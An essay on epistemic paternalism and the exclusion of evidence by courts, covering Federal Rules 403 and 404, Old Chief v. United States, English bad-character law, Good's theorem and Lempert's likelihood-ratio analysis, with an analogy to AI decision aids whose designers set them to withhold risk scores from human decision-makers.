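# Epistemic Paternalism and the Law of Evidence as Precedents for AI Systems That Withhold Information from Human Decision-Makers

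## What are epistemic paternalism and AI curation of evidence?

Epistemic paternalism is the practice of interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they come to believe. The standard example is from the law of evidence, where courts keep some relevant facts from juries because they expect jurors to handle them badly. In AI curation, an AI system selects what information or advice a human decision-maker sees in a given case. This can serve the same purpose, since some experimental decision aids withhold their advice when a model predicts that the human will decide better without it.

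Suppose a man on trial for burglary has a previous conviction for burglary. The prosecutor wants to tell the jury about it, but the judge refuses because she expects the jurors to give it too much weight. They reach their verdict without knowing about the conviction. Now suppose another judge has to decide whether to release a defendant until his trial. Her software has calculated a risk score, which estimates how likely he is to commit another crime or miss his court date if she releases him. The software also uses a model of when such scores help, and it doesn't show her the score because the model predicts that she will judge this defendant better without it.

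Courts routinely make rulings like the one on the conviction. The hidden score comes from an experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, in which Noti and Chen (2022) built such a system and tested it on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, rather than on judges. They write that the usual practice, in courts and in earlier studies, is to show the advice every time.

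### The requirement of total evidence

Withholding of this sort seems at odds with the requirement of total evidence, the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, which many philosophers accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) illustrates the reason for the principle with a man who says his name is Fritz. His word is normally enough to justify believing him. If you then learn that he is a pathological liar, his word no longer supports the belief, and you can't justify it by considering only what he told you. The principle's name goes back to Rudolf Carnap, who stated it in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*.

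The requirement concerns what a person does with evidence she already has, and puts no duty on anyone else. A juror who weighs everything she heard in court satisfies it, even if the judge kept something back. To find fault with the judge, we need a further principle about people who control what others get to see. The philosopher Alvin Goldman formulated one in his 1991 paper *Epistemic Paternalism*. If one person is about to make up her mind on a question and another controls the evidence that reaches her, then from a purely epistemic point of view (one concerned only with knowledge and true belief), the controller should give her all the relevant evidence he can supply at negligible cost. A court that shuts out a witness to save a week of hearings does not breach this principle, because the cost is not negligible. A court that protects what a client told his lawyer is acting for a reason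 that is not epistemic, and so falls outside the principle.

Goldman stated this principle to reject it. Passing on everything makes sense if the listener will give each item its proper weight. Jurors may give an item too much or too little weight, and a controller with good reason to expect this can sometimes bring them closer to the truth by withholding it.

The trouble with the burglary conviction is that jurors may give it more weight than it deserves, whether the man is guilty or innocent. Philosophers use the term "misleading evidence" for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* defines evidence for a claim as misleading when the claim is false, so nobody could screen a trial for such evidence without already knowing who committed the crime.

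Leaving an item out has a drawback even when the prediction about the jurors is right. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, points out that pieces of evidence interact, so an item withheld because of its effect on one question may be needed for another. For example, the conviction might explain how a witness met the defendant in prison, and her testimony may sound invented if the jurors don't hear about it.

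### Goldman's definition and his standard

Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" with the rules of evidence in mind. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes his remark that the framers of those rules sometimes want to protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents put dangerous toys out of reach. A more reliable party guards a less reliable one against error by substituting its own judgment about what the other should consider. Goldman defines the term narrowly, as withholding evidence to make true belief more likely.

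His standard for judging the practice is just as narrow. He says we should ask in what general circumstances it has good "veritistic" outcomes, meaning more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Veritism is the view that true belief is the only thing of final epistemic value, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* credits the term to a 1999 book by Goldman. In the burglary trial, the rule about earlier convictions is good by this standard if juries reach more correct verdicts with it than without it. The outcome of a single trial doesn't settle the question. A jury that convicts the right man for a bad reason would still meet the standard. Pritchard is broadly sympathetic but finds the standard too thin, because knowledge may be worth having in ways that a lucky true belief is not.

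### Three conditions, and some trouble with them

The most detailed account since Goldman's is Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a book-length defence of the practice. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets out its three conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Interference: the act limits someone's freedom to conduct inquiry in whatever way they see fit.
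- Non-consultation: the interferer does not consult them on whether to interfere with them in this way.
- Improvement: the interferer acts for the purpose of making them epistemically better off.

The burglary case is an example of epistemic paternalism because the judge limits what the jurors can find out, without asking them, in order to get a sounder verdict. The hidden risk score is another example, provided that nobody asked the judge who uses the software. Croce adds a medical example in which a health department makes clinicians use a statistical prediction model because they overrate their own diagnostic skill. Forcing a machine's advice on someone can therefore be epistemic paternalism, as can hiding it.

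The improvement condition concerns the purpose of an interference, not its results, so a rule meant to make jurors more accurate is still paternalistic if it makes them less accurate. The three conditions do not determine whether an interference is justified, and Ahlstrom-Vij has separate requirements for that.

Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, argues that defining epistemic paternalism only as withholding information misses most of the ways people steer each other's beliefs. A doctor can tell a patient about a condition the patient has chosen not to know about. A teacher can present two theories fairly and then dwell on the value of simplicity, knowing this will tip the class towards the simpler one. Someone can present evidence in an order that changes the conclusion, teach a false theory as a step towards a true one, or threaten a person into cultivating a belief.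 In some of these cases the person ends up with more evidence than before. Jackson therefore prefers to define epistemic paternalism in terms of interfering with inquiry. She adds that the interference must be intentional and significant, though she admits that "significant" is still vague. Otherwise, anyone who wrote a philosophy book would be acting paternalistically towards every student who learned something from it.

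She also wants to replace the second condition with lack of consent. Suppose I ask whether I may interfere, you say no, and I go ahead. I have consulted you, and I have surely acted paternalistically. The objection is good against the bare word "consult". It loses most of its force on Croce's reading, where the condition covers an interferer who knows what the other person wants and disregards it. (Ahlstrom-Vij himself writes "without his or her consent" in the summary of his book, so the gap between the two versions may be smaller than it looks.)

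Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, the introduction to a collection of essays, observe that people who take on the role of juror willingly accept that others will keep some information from them, as do scientists who run blinded experiments. If accepting the role counts as consent, then a test based on consent excludes the jury, the central example of epistemic paternalism. The jury still counts under a test based on consultation, because nobody asks these jurors about this conviction. Bernal and Axtell contrast such roles with cases where people do not know that anyone is interfering. A judge whose software silently drops risk scores could be in either position, depending on whether she has had notice of withholding, meaning that someone has told her the system holds something back.

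A last difficulty is motive. Judges care about what jurors believe mainly because they want the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and Jackson suspects that a judge who expected false beliefs to produce those results would stop protecting true ones. Pritchard notes that the main beneficiaries are defendants, not jurors. Jackson concludes that epistemic paternalism hardly ever happens if it requires a purely epistemic motive. If mixed motives are enough, it is harder to distinguish from ordinary paternalism. Comparing courts with software requires allowing mixed motives, since nobody builds a risk tool only to give judges truer beliefs about defendants.

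### Who does what

In a common-law jury trial, the parties, not the court, gather most of the evidence and decide what to offer. If one side objects to an item, the judge rules on whether the jury may have it. A ruling that keeps it from the jury is called an exclusion. The jury, as the fact-finder, then decides what happened. Lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge excluded and have argued about it, often while the jury was out of the room. In a trial without a jury, the judge is also the fact-finder and may have to ignore something she has just read.

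An AI-assisted decision involves different parties. A developer builds the system. A deploying institution, such as a court or a hospital, uses it and decides what to tell its staff. A human decision-maker makes the final choice about the affected person. A rule called the advice policy determines when the decision-maker sees the system's advice. Developers can write this rule by hand or have a program learn it from data.

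Noti and Chen used a learned policy to decide when to show participants a risk model's estimate. The participant first read a description of a defendant and predicted the risk, from 0% to 100%. The policy, a separate model, then based its decision on the description, the risk model's estimate and the participant's prediction. If the policy showed the estimate, the participant could revise the prediction; otherwise, the first prediction stood.

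To train the policy, the researchers took 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier study and labeled each one by whether the risk model had come closer to the truth than the person. This label comes very close to Goldman's standard, but it is a proxy because it records which prediction was more accurate, not whether seeing the model's estimate would have improved the person's answer. That depends on how people react to advice.

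| Task | Jury trial | AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Write the general rule | Legislatures, courts and their rule-making committees | Developer, sometimes with the deploying institution |
| Supply the item | A party | The risk model |
| Apply the rule to the item | Trial judge | Advice policy |
| Decide | Jury | Human decision-maker |
| Live with the result | Defendant, or the parties to a civil case | Affected person |

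The analogy is loose in at least two ways. In Noti and Chen's procedure, no party offers the evidence and argues for admitting it. Their policy also decides whether to show the machine's estimate after receiving the human's tentative answer, as if a trial judge asked the jurors which way they were leaning before ruling on whether to admit the conviction. A participant who knew how the policy worked could therefore take a missing estimate as a sign that her first answer was probably at least as good as the machine's.

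Noti and Chen used one model to estimate risk and another to decide when to show people the estimate, a separation that a lawyer would recognise. A single model trained to do both might learn to skew its estimates to push people towards better answers. With two models, the one that estimates risk is trained only for accuracy.

Computer scientists use "selective prediction" for designs in which a model withholds predictions likely to be unreliable or harmful and leaves the decision to the human. In the simplest version, the model abstains when its confidence is low. Noti and Chen's policy goes further by comparing the model with the particular person who is about to decide.

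Such designs are proposed because people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. Noti and Chen analyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people made a prediction, always saw the algorithm's prediction next, and could then revise their own. The person's first prediction was strictly more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in 32% of those, or roughly one in nine of all predictions, the person's answer got worse after they saw the algorithm's. Noti and Chen also raise the opposite worry, without claiming to have shown it, that people who see advice on every case may learn to ignore it.

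### Hiding, delaying, summarising and warning

Only hiding evidence leaves the decision-maker with less of it when she decides, as when the jury never hears of the conviction or the judge never sees the score.

Delaying information changes the order in which people see it but not how much they eventually see. In the experiment just described, everyone saw the algorithm's prediction, but only after committing to their own answer. The order can still matter. Jackson cites Bansback and colleagues (2014), who argue that patients choose better when the most important information comes first. She notes that something has to come first, so whoever arranges the material cannot avoid influencing the reader. Noti and Chen's system combines delay with hiding, since it shows advice only after a delay and never shows some of it. Isolating the effect of hiding requires comparing this system with one that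 delays the advice but always shows it, because a comparison with a tool that displays its score from the start would mix the two effects.

A summary replaces the original with something shorter. A risk score is a summary that reduces a defendant's history to a number. Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment also had the description of the defendant, so the number added to what they knew. If an official receives only the number, or only a language model's paragraph about a long file, and can't open the file, she can't see what the summary omits and may have no idea what it was.

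A warning accompanies information that decision-makers still receive, and is meant to change how much weight they give it. In court, a judge can give a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use evidence for one purpose only. For example, she might tell them to consider a defendant's past conviction when deciding whether he is a truthful witness, but not when deciding whether he is likely to commit burglary. A risk tool could similarly print its score with a note that it is often wrong about very young defendants. An instruction to disregard tells jurors not to use an item at all. Unlike exclusion, it comes after they have heard the item, so it works only if they can put it out of their minds.

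## Which relevant evidence do courts keep from juries?

In American federal courts, relevant evidence goes to the jury unless the judge has a specific ground for excluding it. Judges exclude some relevant evidence because jurors are likely to misuse it, and some to protect interests other than an accurate verdict, such as the trust between lawyers and their clients.

### Relevance and the Rule 403 test

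Federal judges apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 and which the House Judiciary Committee publishes in an official text, *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the outcome of the case. The burglar's old conviction meets this very low standard, because a man who has burgled before is at least slightly more likely to have done so again than a man who never has. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible by default, and irrelevant evidence is always inadmissible.

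The broadest exception is Rule 403. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time, or needless repetition substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning how much it should change a reasonable person's belief about a disputed fact. The first three dangers concern how jurors reason, while the last three concern efficiency and could justify exclusion even if jurors never made a mistake.

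The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice in its notes as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", which is often an emotional one. Damage to one side's case isn't enough, since all good prosecution evidence damages the defendant's. Photographs of a murder victim's wounds may help to prove how she died, but they may also make jurors angry enough to convict whoever is on trial. According to the notes, which Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) reprints, a judge weighing unfair prejudice should consider whether a limiting instruction would probably work, and may also consider whether the party could prove the same point in another way.

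The word "substantially" tilts the test towards admission. If the danger and the probative value are about equal, the evidence comes in, and it still comes in if the danger is only a little greater. There are no units for any of this, so two careful judges can disagree about the same photograph. For some kinds of evidence the rule-makers set the balance differently:

| Evidence | When the judge may admit it |
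|---|---|
| Most relevant evidence (Rule 403) | Unless the dangers substantially outweigh its probative value |
| A testifying defendant's conviction for a serious crime not involving dishonesty, offered to show that he is an untruthful witness (Rule 609) | Only if its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on him |
| An alleged victim's other sexual behaviour, in a civil case about sexual misconduct (Rule 412) | Only if its probative value is much greater than the risk of harming a victim or unfairly prejudicing one of the parties |

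If the burglar testifies in his own defence, Rule 609 may allow the prosecutor to bring up his conviction to attack his honesty. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts have misapplied the rule and admitted convictions that resemble the crime charged or are otherwise inflammatory. His committee proposed admitting such convictions only if their value as evidence substantially outweighs the prejudice. Bantz (2026), in *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, reports that the executive arm of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, has since intervened and that the Justice Department has withdrawn its support for the proposal.

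### Rules for whole categories of evidence

Some evidence is inadmissible for a particular purpose even if its value would outweigh its risks in the individual case. Under Rule 404, a party generally may not use evidence of a person's character, or of his other crimes and wrongs, to show that he acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. Lawyers call the inference that he did it before, so he probably did it this time, propensity reasoning. A prosecutor may still offer the same facts for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, a plan or identity. For example, if the burglar in the present case entered through a skylight and relocked it with the same home-made tool that the defendant used in an earlier burglary, the earlier burglary could help to identify the defendant. The prosecutor would have to explain this purpose to the defence in writing before the trial,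 and the judge could still exclude the evidence under Rule 403. As an exception, defendants in criminal cases may offer evidence of a relevant trait of their own or, within limits, of the alleged victim's. The prosecutor may then offer evidence to rebut it.

The character rule is usually defended on grounds of accuracy. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that courts reject such evidence because "it is said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. He also thought that a defendant with a bad record should have a fair chance to answer the particular charge, which is a concern about fairness as well as accuracy. Congress has made large exceptions. Since 1995, Rules 413 to 415 have let judges admit evidence of a person's other sexual assaults or acts of child molestation in cases about the same kind of conduct, for any relevant purpose,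 including to show propensity. It is hard to see why jurors would weigh an old sexual assault more calmly than an old burglary, so these exceptions probably reflect a view that prosecutors need this evidence more than evidence of other past crimes.

The main reason for the hearsay rule (Rules 801 to 807) is also accuracy. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Suppose a police officer testifies that a neighbour told her, "I saw him climb out of the window." The neighbour's statement is hearsay if the prosecutor uses it to prove that the man climbed out of the window, but not if the prosecutor uses it only to explain why the officer went to the house. Because the neighbour is not in court, the defence can't ask him how dark it was or whether he holds a grudge. The rule has many exceptions for statements that seem more trustworthy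 than most, such as routine business records and things people say in the shock of an event.

An amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress in April follows the same reasoning. From December 1, 2026, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts her testimony will not count as hearsay, so long as the other side can question her about it. The old version also required her to have made the statement under oath at a formal proceeding. Furman's committee expects the hearsay rule to be of little use against AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

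Rule 407 concerns repairs after an accident. If a customer falls on a shop's stairs and the owner then installs a handrail, the customer may not use the handrail to prove that the owner was negligent. She may use it to prove that he controlled the stairs, if he denies it. The rule rests mainly on policy, since owners might put off repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault. A weaker argument for the rule is accuracy, since a careful owner might add a handrail even after an accident that was nobody's fault.

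Rule 411 keeps out evidence that someone did or didn't have liability insurance if a party offers it to show carelessness. The reason for this rule is accuracy, since buying insurance is hardly a sign of carelessness, and jurors who know an insurer will pay may find against a defendant they would otherwise have cleared.

Courts exclude some evidence for policy reasons, even though it may be excellent. Privileges protect confidential communications, such as what a client tells his lawyer. Courts also exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, chiefly to remove the incentive for unlawful searches. Drugs are no weaker as evidence because the search that found them was unlawful, so excluding them lets some guilty people go free.

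If jurors always gave evidence exactly the weight it deserves, courts would have little reason for the rules on character, hearsay and insurance, but they would still have reason for privileges and the rule on repairs. Only the first group, which is based on accuracy, is epistemic paternalism.

### *Old Chief v. United States*

*The Supreme Court, 1996 Term* (1997), a review of the Court's decisions, repeats a description of Rule 403 as "the cornerstone" of the federal rules. The Court had seldom examined the rule before January 1997, when it applied it to a problem much like that of the burglar's conviction.

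Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight in which someone fired at least one shot. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a violent crime, and possessing a gun after a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. To prove the last charge, they had to prove the earlier conviction, which was for a 1988 assault that caused serious injury. The jury deciding whether he had committed an armed assault was therefore going to learn that he had committed an assault before.

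Old Chief offered to stipulate, or formally concede, that he had a conviction of the required kind if the judge would keep the name and details of the crime from the jury. The prosecutor refused, and the judge sided with the prosecutor. The jury saw the full record and convicted Old Chief on every count, and the appeals court upheld the convictions.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower court by five votes to four in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Justice Souter first rejected one of Old Chief's arguments, that the name of the crime had become irrelevant once he admitted the conviction, because evidence can be relevant to a point that nobody disputes. The record could therefore be excluded only under Rule 403.

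Souter described two ways a past crime can lead jurors to convict on an improper basis. They may infer from it that the defendant has a bad character and so probably committed the crime charged. Or they may be unsure whether he did it but convict him anyway, because they think a bad man deserves punishment or that others are safer with him in prison. Overrating the old crime is an error about probability, but jurors could convict a man for being bad even if they judged the facts correctly.

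Souter then had to decide whether a judge should consider the record of conviction in isolation or compare it with other available proof of the same point. He chose comparison, because otherwise a party with two equally good ways of proving something could always pick the more inflammatory one and risk nothing worse than having to fall back on the other. Here the admission already proved the earlier conviction. The record added only the name of the crime, which increased the danger without adding legitimate proof, since any qualifying crime would do for the gun charge.

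The prosecutors had relied on the principle that they may prove their case with evidence of their own choosing. Souter agreed that this is normally right, and his reasons point to risks in excluding evidence generally. A single piece of evidence often bears on several points, as when an account of a shooting shows both who fired and why. Concrete detail also helps jurors face the difficult duty of sending someone to prison. Jurors also expect certain kinds of proof, and if the charge involves a gun that the prosecutor doesn't produce, they may hold its absence against him. If he interrupts his account to read out a bare admission instead, they "may well wonder what they are being kept from knowing", so a judge who excludes evidence can't assume that jurors will reason as though it had never existed.

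He thought Old Chief's conviction did not raise these problems, because it was a legal status that a court had given him years before the fight. The jury could follow the whole fight without knowing what the earlier crime was. The holding is therefore limited to cases in which the prosecution offers the record solely to prove that the defendant has a conviction, and in which the name or nature of the old crime might taint the verdict.

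Justice O'Connor, in a dissent that three colleagues joined, argued that the prosecution can't be acting unfairly when it directly proves something the law requires it to prove. Rule 404 forbids using old crimes to show character, she argued, but that was not the prosecutors' purpose. Congress had written the law about people convicted of "a crime", which she took to mean a specific, named crime. She thought jurors would find a missing name as puzzling as any other gap in the evidence. And because the prosecution must prove every element of a charge beyond reasonable doubt, whatever the defendant concedes, she thought it should have wide freedom in how it does so.

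These points explain why the record was relevant, but not why the jury needed the name of the crime when an admission proved the same element. O'Connor's complaint that the majority was vague is harder to answer. She asked whether the problem was the assault itself, details such as the victim's name, or the similarity to the other charges, and whether a different felony would have been acceptable. Souter replied only that the risk varies from case to case and is especially obvious when the old crime resembles the new one, so trial judges still have to guess which convictions will inflame a jury.

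### Bentham's objection

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought courts excluded far too much evidence. In *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), he argued that a court should hear all the evidence unless the delay and expense of obtaining it were likely to outweigh its value. Josey, in *Jeremy Bentham and Canadian Evidence Law*, explains that Bentham's main concern was "rectitude of decision", which requires getting the facts right. A court can't give evidence its proper weight if it never hears it. Where evidence was likely to mislead, Bentham preferred to caution the people weighing it.

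Bentham was scathing about the privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers. Its defenders said a lawyer who revealed a client's confession would be committing treachery, and Bentham mocked this as an excuse for hiding guilt. He reasoned that the privilege helps only the guilty, because an innocent client has nothing to confess.

Defenders of the common law answer him differently for different rules. They say the character rule serves the truth because jurors overrate a defendant's past. Jackson appealed to "practical experience" for this in *Michelson*, but judges had little way of checking how jurors behave, since they rarely learn why a jury decided as it did.

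The usual defense of privileges is that courts should care about more than truth. Josey lists the protection of constitutional rights and the proper administration of justice as goals of Canadian evidence law, alongside the search for truth. But privileges can also be defended on Bentham's own terms. If lawyers had to reveal what their clients told them, clients would tell them less, and much of the evidence he wanted would never exist. Innocent clients would hold things back too, because frightened people often can't tell which facts are damaging.

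Modern American law partly matches what Bentham wanted. Relevant evidence is admissible by default, and Rule 403 lets judges exclude it to avoid undue delay or wasted time, much as he would have. The remaining disagreement over accuracy is mostly about whether to warn jurors about evidence that might mislead them or to keep it from them.

### Courts that exclude less

England and Wales moved in Bentham's direction with the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Until then, evidence of a defendant's bad character was generally inadmissible, with some exceptions. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* (2003) describe the new scheme as an "inclusionary approach". Bad character covers previous convictions and other reprehensible behaviour, and a court may hear about it in any of seven situations:

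- All the parties agree to it.
- The defendant brings it up himself.
- The court needs it to make sense of the rest of the case.
- It bears on an important issue between the prosecution and the defendant.
- It has substantial probative value on an important issue between co-defendants.
- It corrects a false impression that the defendant has given of himself.
- The defendant has attacked someone else's character.

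In English law, the issues between the defendant and the prosecution can include whether he has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged. A prosecutor may therefore offer an old burglary conviction to support the inference that Rule 404 forbids, though the judge can exclude it if it would make the trial too unfair. *Bad Character Evidence*, by Hannibal and Mountford, gives *R v Hanson* (2005) as the leading case. In *Hanson*, the Court of Appeal understood Parliament's purpose as helping to convict the guilty on evidence without exposing the innocent to conviction by prejudice. It added that a single earlier conviction for the same kind of offence will often not show a propensity, so an English jury might not hear about the old burglary either.

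Rao (2025) writes in *A Practical Guide to Bad Character Evidence for Criminal Practitioners* that Parliament thinks fact-finders "need assistance" to judge a person objectively, so the reform did not rest on a belief that jurors handle such evidence well. English judges give that assistance more by directing jurors on how to use the evidence than by withholding it.

Courts in continental Europe go further in admitting evidence. In Germany and France, judges decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Under an older system, the law fixed this in advance, so that two eyewitnesses could amount to full proof and one could not. German criminal courts must investigate every fact that matters to the decision, and neither country has a general ban on hearsay or character evidence like the American one. Continental courts do exclude some evidence on policy grounds. For example,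 a German court may not use a confession that the police extracted by force, and close relatives of the accused may refuse to testify.

Excluding evidence for the sake of accuracy would be awkward in these courts because the presiding judge has usually already seen it in the case file before the trial starts. She also has to explain the decision in a written judgment, which lets a higher court see how she weighed a previous conviction. American juries generally give no reasons for a criminal verdict, so a trial judge who expects jurors to misuse a conviction has to act before they hear of it.

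## How can less evidence lead to a more accurate decision?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't make an ideal decision-maker's choices worse on average. Anyone who argues that excluding evidence improves accuracy therefore has to explain which of the proof's assumptions real people fail to meet. Jurors might give a piece of evidence too much weight, count it twice, or attend to it at the expense of better evidence. It might also change what they are trying to achieve.

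### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from the fact that a champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact together with everything else they know. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do better by acting on it. Frank Ramsey had already left a similar proof in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

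In Good's setting, a decision-maker can either choose an act now or first make an observation that costs her nothing. Write P(Hᵢ) for her probability that hypothesis i is true, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) for the probability of observing result k if it is true, and uᵢⱼ for the value to her, or utility, of act j if it is true. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The left side is the expected utility of observing first and then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing straight away, which means picking one act for all results. Observing first can't lower her expected utility, since she could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. The two sides are equal if a single act is best whatever she observes.

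For example, take 700 defendants, 600 of them guilty, whom a jury cannot tell apart. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The jury should then convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%, because at that point a 10% chance of the worse mistake balances a 90% chance of the other. Here the probability is 86%, so the jury acquits everyone. If each wrongful acquittal counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 600 units. Now suppose the jury learns who has a previous conviction, and that 240 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent have one. The probability of guilt in this group is 92%, so the jury convicts all 260, and the 20 wrongful convictions count as 180 units of harm. The jury still acquits everyone else, including 360 guilty people, so the total harm falls to 540 units. The information helped on average, even though 20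 innocent people would have been better off without it.

Good also treated looking through the evidence one already has as a free observation, so the proof supports the requirement of total evidence. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, bases a recent defence of the requirement on it. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false", since the proof works only under these assumptions:

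- The decision-maker updates correctly, which means that she starts with the right probabilities for each result and revises her beliefs to match what she observes.
- The observation is free, and this includes the time and effort of understanding it.
- She chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and her utilities are the ones we want the decision to serve.
- Making the observation doesn't change the facts that her success depends on. (This hardly matters at a trial, where the crime is already over.)

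The theorem concerns only what a decision-maker should expect given her own beliefs. A juror who wrongly thinks that hardly any innocent people have criminal records can reason correctly from that belief, and she will expect hearing about a defendant's record to improve her decision. A judge who knows the real figures may expect it to make the juror's decision worse.

Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to people who update on uncertain information. Hearing an unreliable witness therefore does not threaten accuracy if the jurors can tell how unreliable she is.

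### Giving evidence too much weight

The legal scholar Richard Lempert applied this kind of reasoning to the rules of evidence in *Modeling Relevance* (1977). He measures the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. To update correctly, a juror multiplies the odds of guilt by this ratio. If the odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 2, the new odds are 2 to 1, a 67% probability of guilt. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, so it is irrelevant, which matches the test in Rule 401. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of relevance.

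Jurors can get the ratio badly wrong if they don't know how common a trait is. In one of Lempert's invented examples, a man on trial for assault is a heroin addict. One in 500 assailants is an addict, compared with one in 1,000 other people, so the ratio is 2. A juror who thinks only one in 10,000 other people is an addict will use a ratio of 20.

Return to the burglar with the old conviction, and suppose that its true ratio is 2 but the jurors treat it as 6. They will convict if they think the probability of guilt is at least 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The effect of excluding the conviction depends on the odds they have reached from the other evidence:

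| Odds from the other evidence | Conviction excluded | Conviction used correctly | Conviction overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75%, acquit | 86%, acquit | 95%, convict |
| 6 to 1 | 86%, acquit | 92%, convict | 97%, convict |

In the first case, the evidence as a whole doesn't justify a guilty verdict, and the jurors reach the right decision only if the judge excludes the prior conviction. In the second, the evidence does justify a guilty verdict, and excluding the conviction leads the jurors to the wrong decision. They misread the conviction just as badly in both cases, but in the second they reach the right decision despite misreading it.

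With these ratios, excluding the evidence corrects the verdict if the other evidence puts the odds between 1.5 and 4.5 to 1. It makes a correct verdict wrong if the odds are between 4.5 and 9 to 1, and otherwise makes no difference.

A general condition also determines when exclusion brings jurors closer to the right level of confidence. It is easiest to see with logarithms, which turn multiplying odds into adding. O is the odds from the other evidence, L is the true ratio, and M is the ratio the jurors use, where M > L > 1.

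- The correct answer is log O + log L.
- Without the item, jurors stay at log O, so they are too low by log L.
- With the item, they reach log O + log M, so they are too high by log M − log L.

Exclusion leaves them closer if log M − log L is greater than log L, which is the same as M > L². Jurors would therefore have to treat an item that doubles the odds as more than quadrupling them. (Exclusion also leaves them closer if they read the item backwards, as evidence of innocence.) Whether M > L² doesn't determine whether exclusion improves the verdict in a particular case. The condition holds in both rows of the table, since 6 is more than 4, but exclusion helps in only one. It does determine which of the two ranges where exclusion matters is wider. The range where exclusion corrects the verdict spans a factor of M/L, here 3, and the range where it makes the verdict wrong spans a factor of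 L, here 2. If cases were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, exclusion would correct more verdicts than it spoiled exactly when M > L².

Lempert doesn't state this condition, but his examples fall on either side of it. He writes that misreading a ratio of 2 as 20 may well be a critical mistake for a jury, and that misreading 100 as 1,000 is less likely to be. Twenty is far more than 2², while 1,000 is far less than 100². His own explanation is that very strong evidence usually leads to the same verdict whether or not jurors exaggerate it. With a 90% threshold, an item with a ratio of 100 justifies conviction even if the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at only 9%, so withholding it would lead to a great many wrong verdicts. He concludes that judges are right to admit strong evidence even if jurors will overrate it, and that it is better to give jurors the information they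 need to weigh it properly.

A similar test in the literature on hearsay rates the credibility of evidence from 0 to 100. The value of the evidence is the rating an expert would give it, and the gap is the amount by which jurors overrate it. Under this test, a judge should exclude the evidence only if the gap exceeds the value. If experts would give a statement 30 and jurors would give it 61, the gap is 31 and exclusion is barely justified. If experts would give it more than 50, no gap can be large enough to justify exclusion. If value is measured by log L instead, the condition becomes M > L². That scale has no upper limit, so a large enough gap could in principle justify excluding any evidence. On either scale, the gap should be measured after cross-examination and closing speeches, which may have corrected the jurors' first impression.

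Longer chains of inference leave more room for error. In *The Meaning of Probative Value and Prejudice in Federal Rule of Evidence*, Imwinkelried (1988) quotes the example of a man accused of murder who had written a love letter to the victim's wife. To get from the letter to the killing, jurors must infer that he loved her, wanted her to himself, wished her husband gone, planned to kill him, and carried out the plan. Each step may seem natural, but if each had an 80% chance of being right given the one before, all five would be right only about a third of the time.

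### Spending attention on the wrong evidence

Excluding evidence can improve verdicts even if jurors never misread anything, according to a model by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012) in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*. In the model, some evidence is tiring to work through, and jurors study it only if a better verdict seems worth the effort. By removing an easy item, a judge may get them to study a harder and more informative one.

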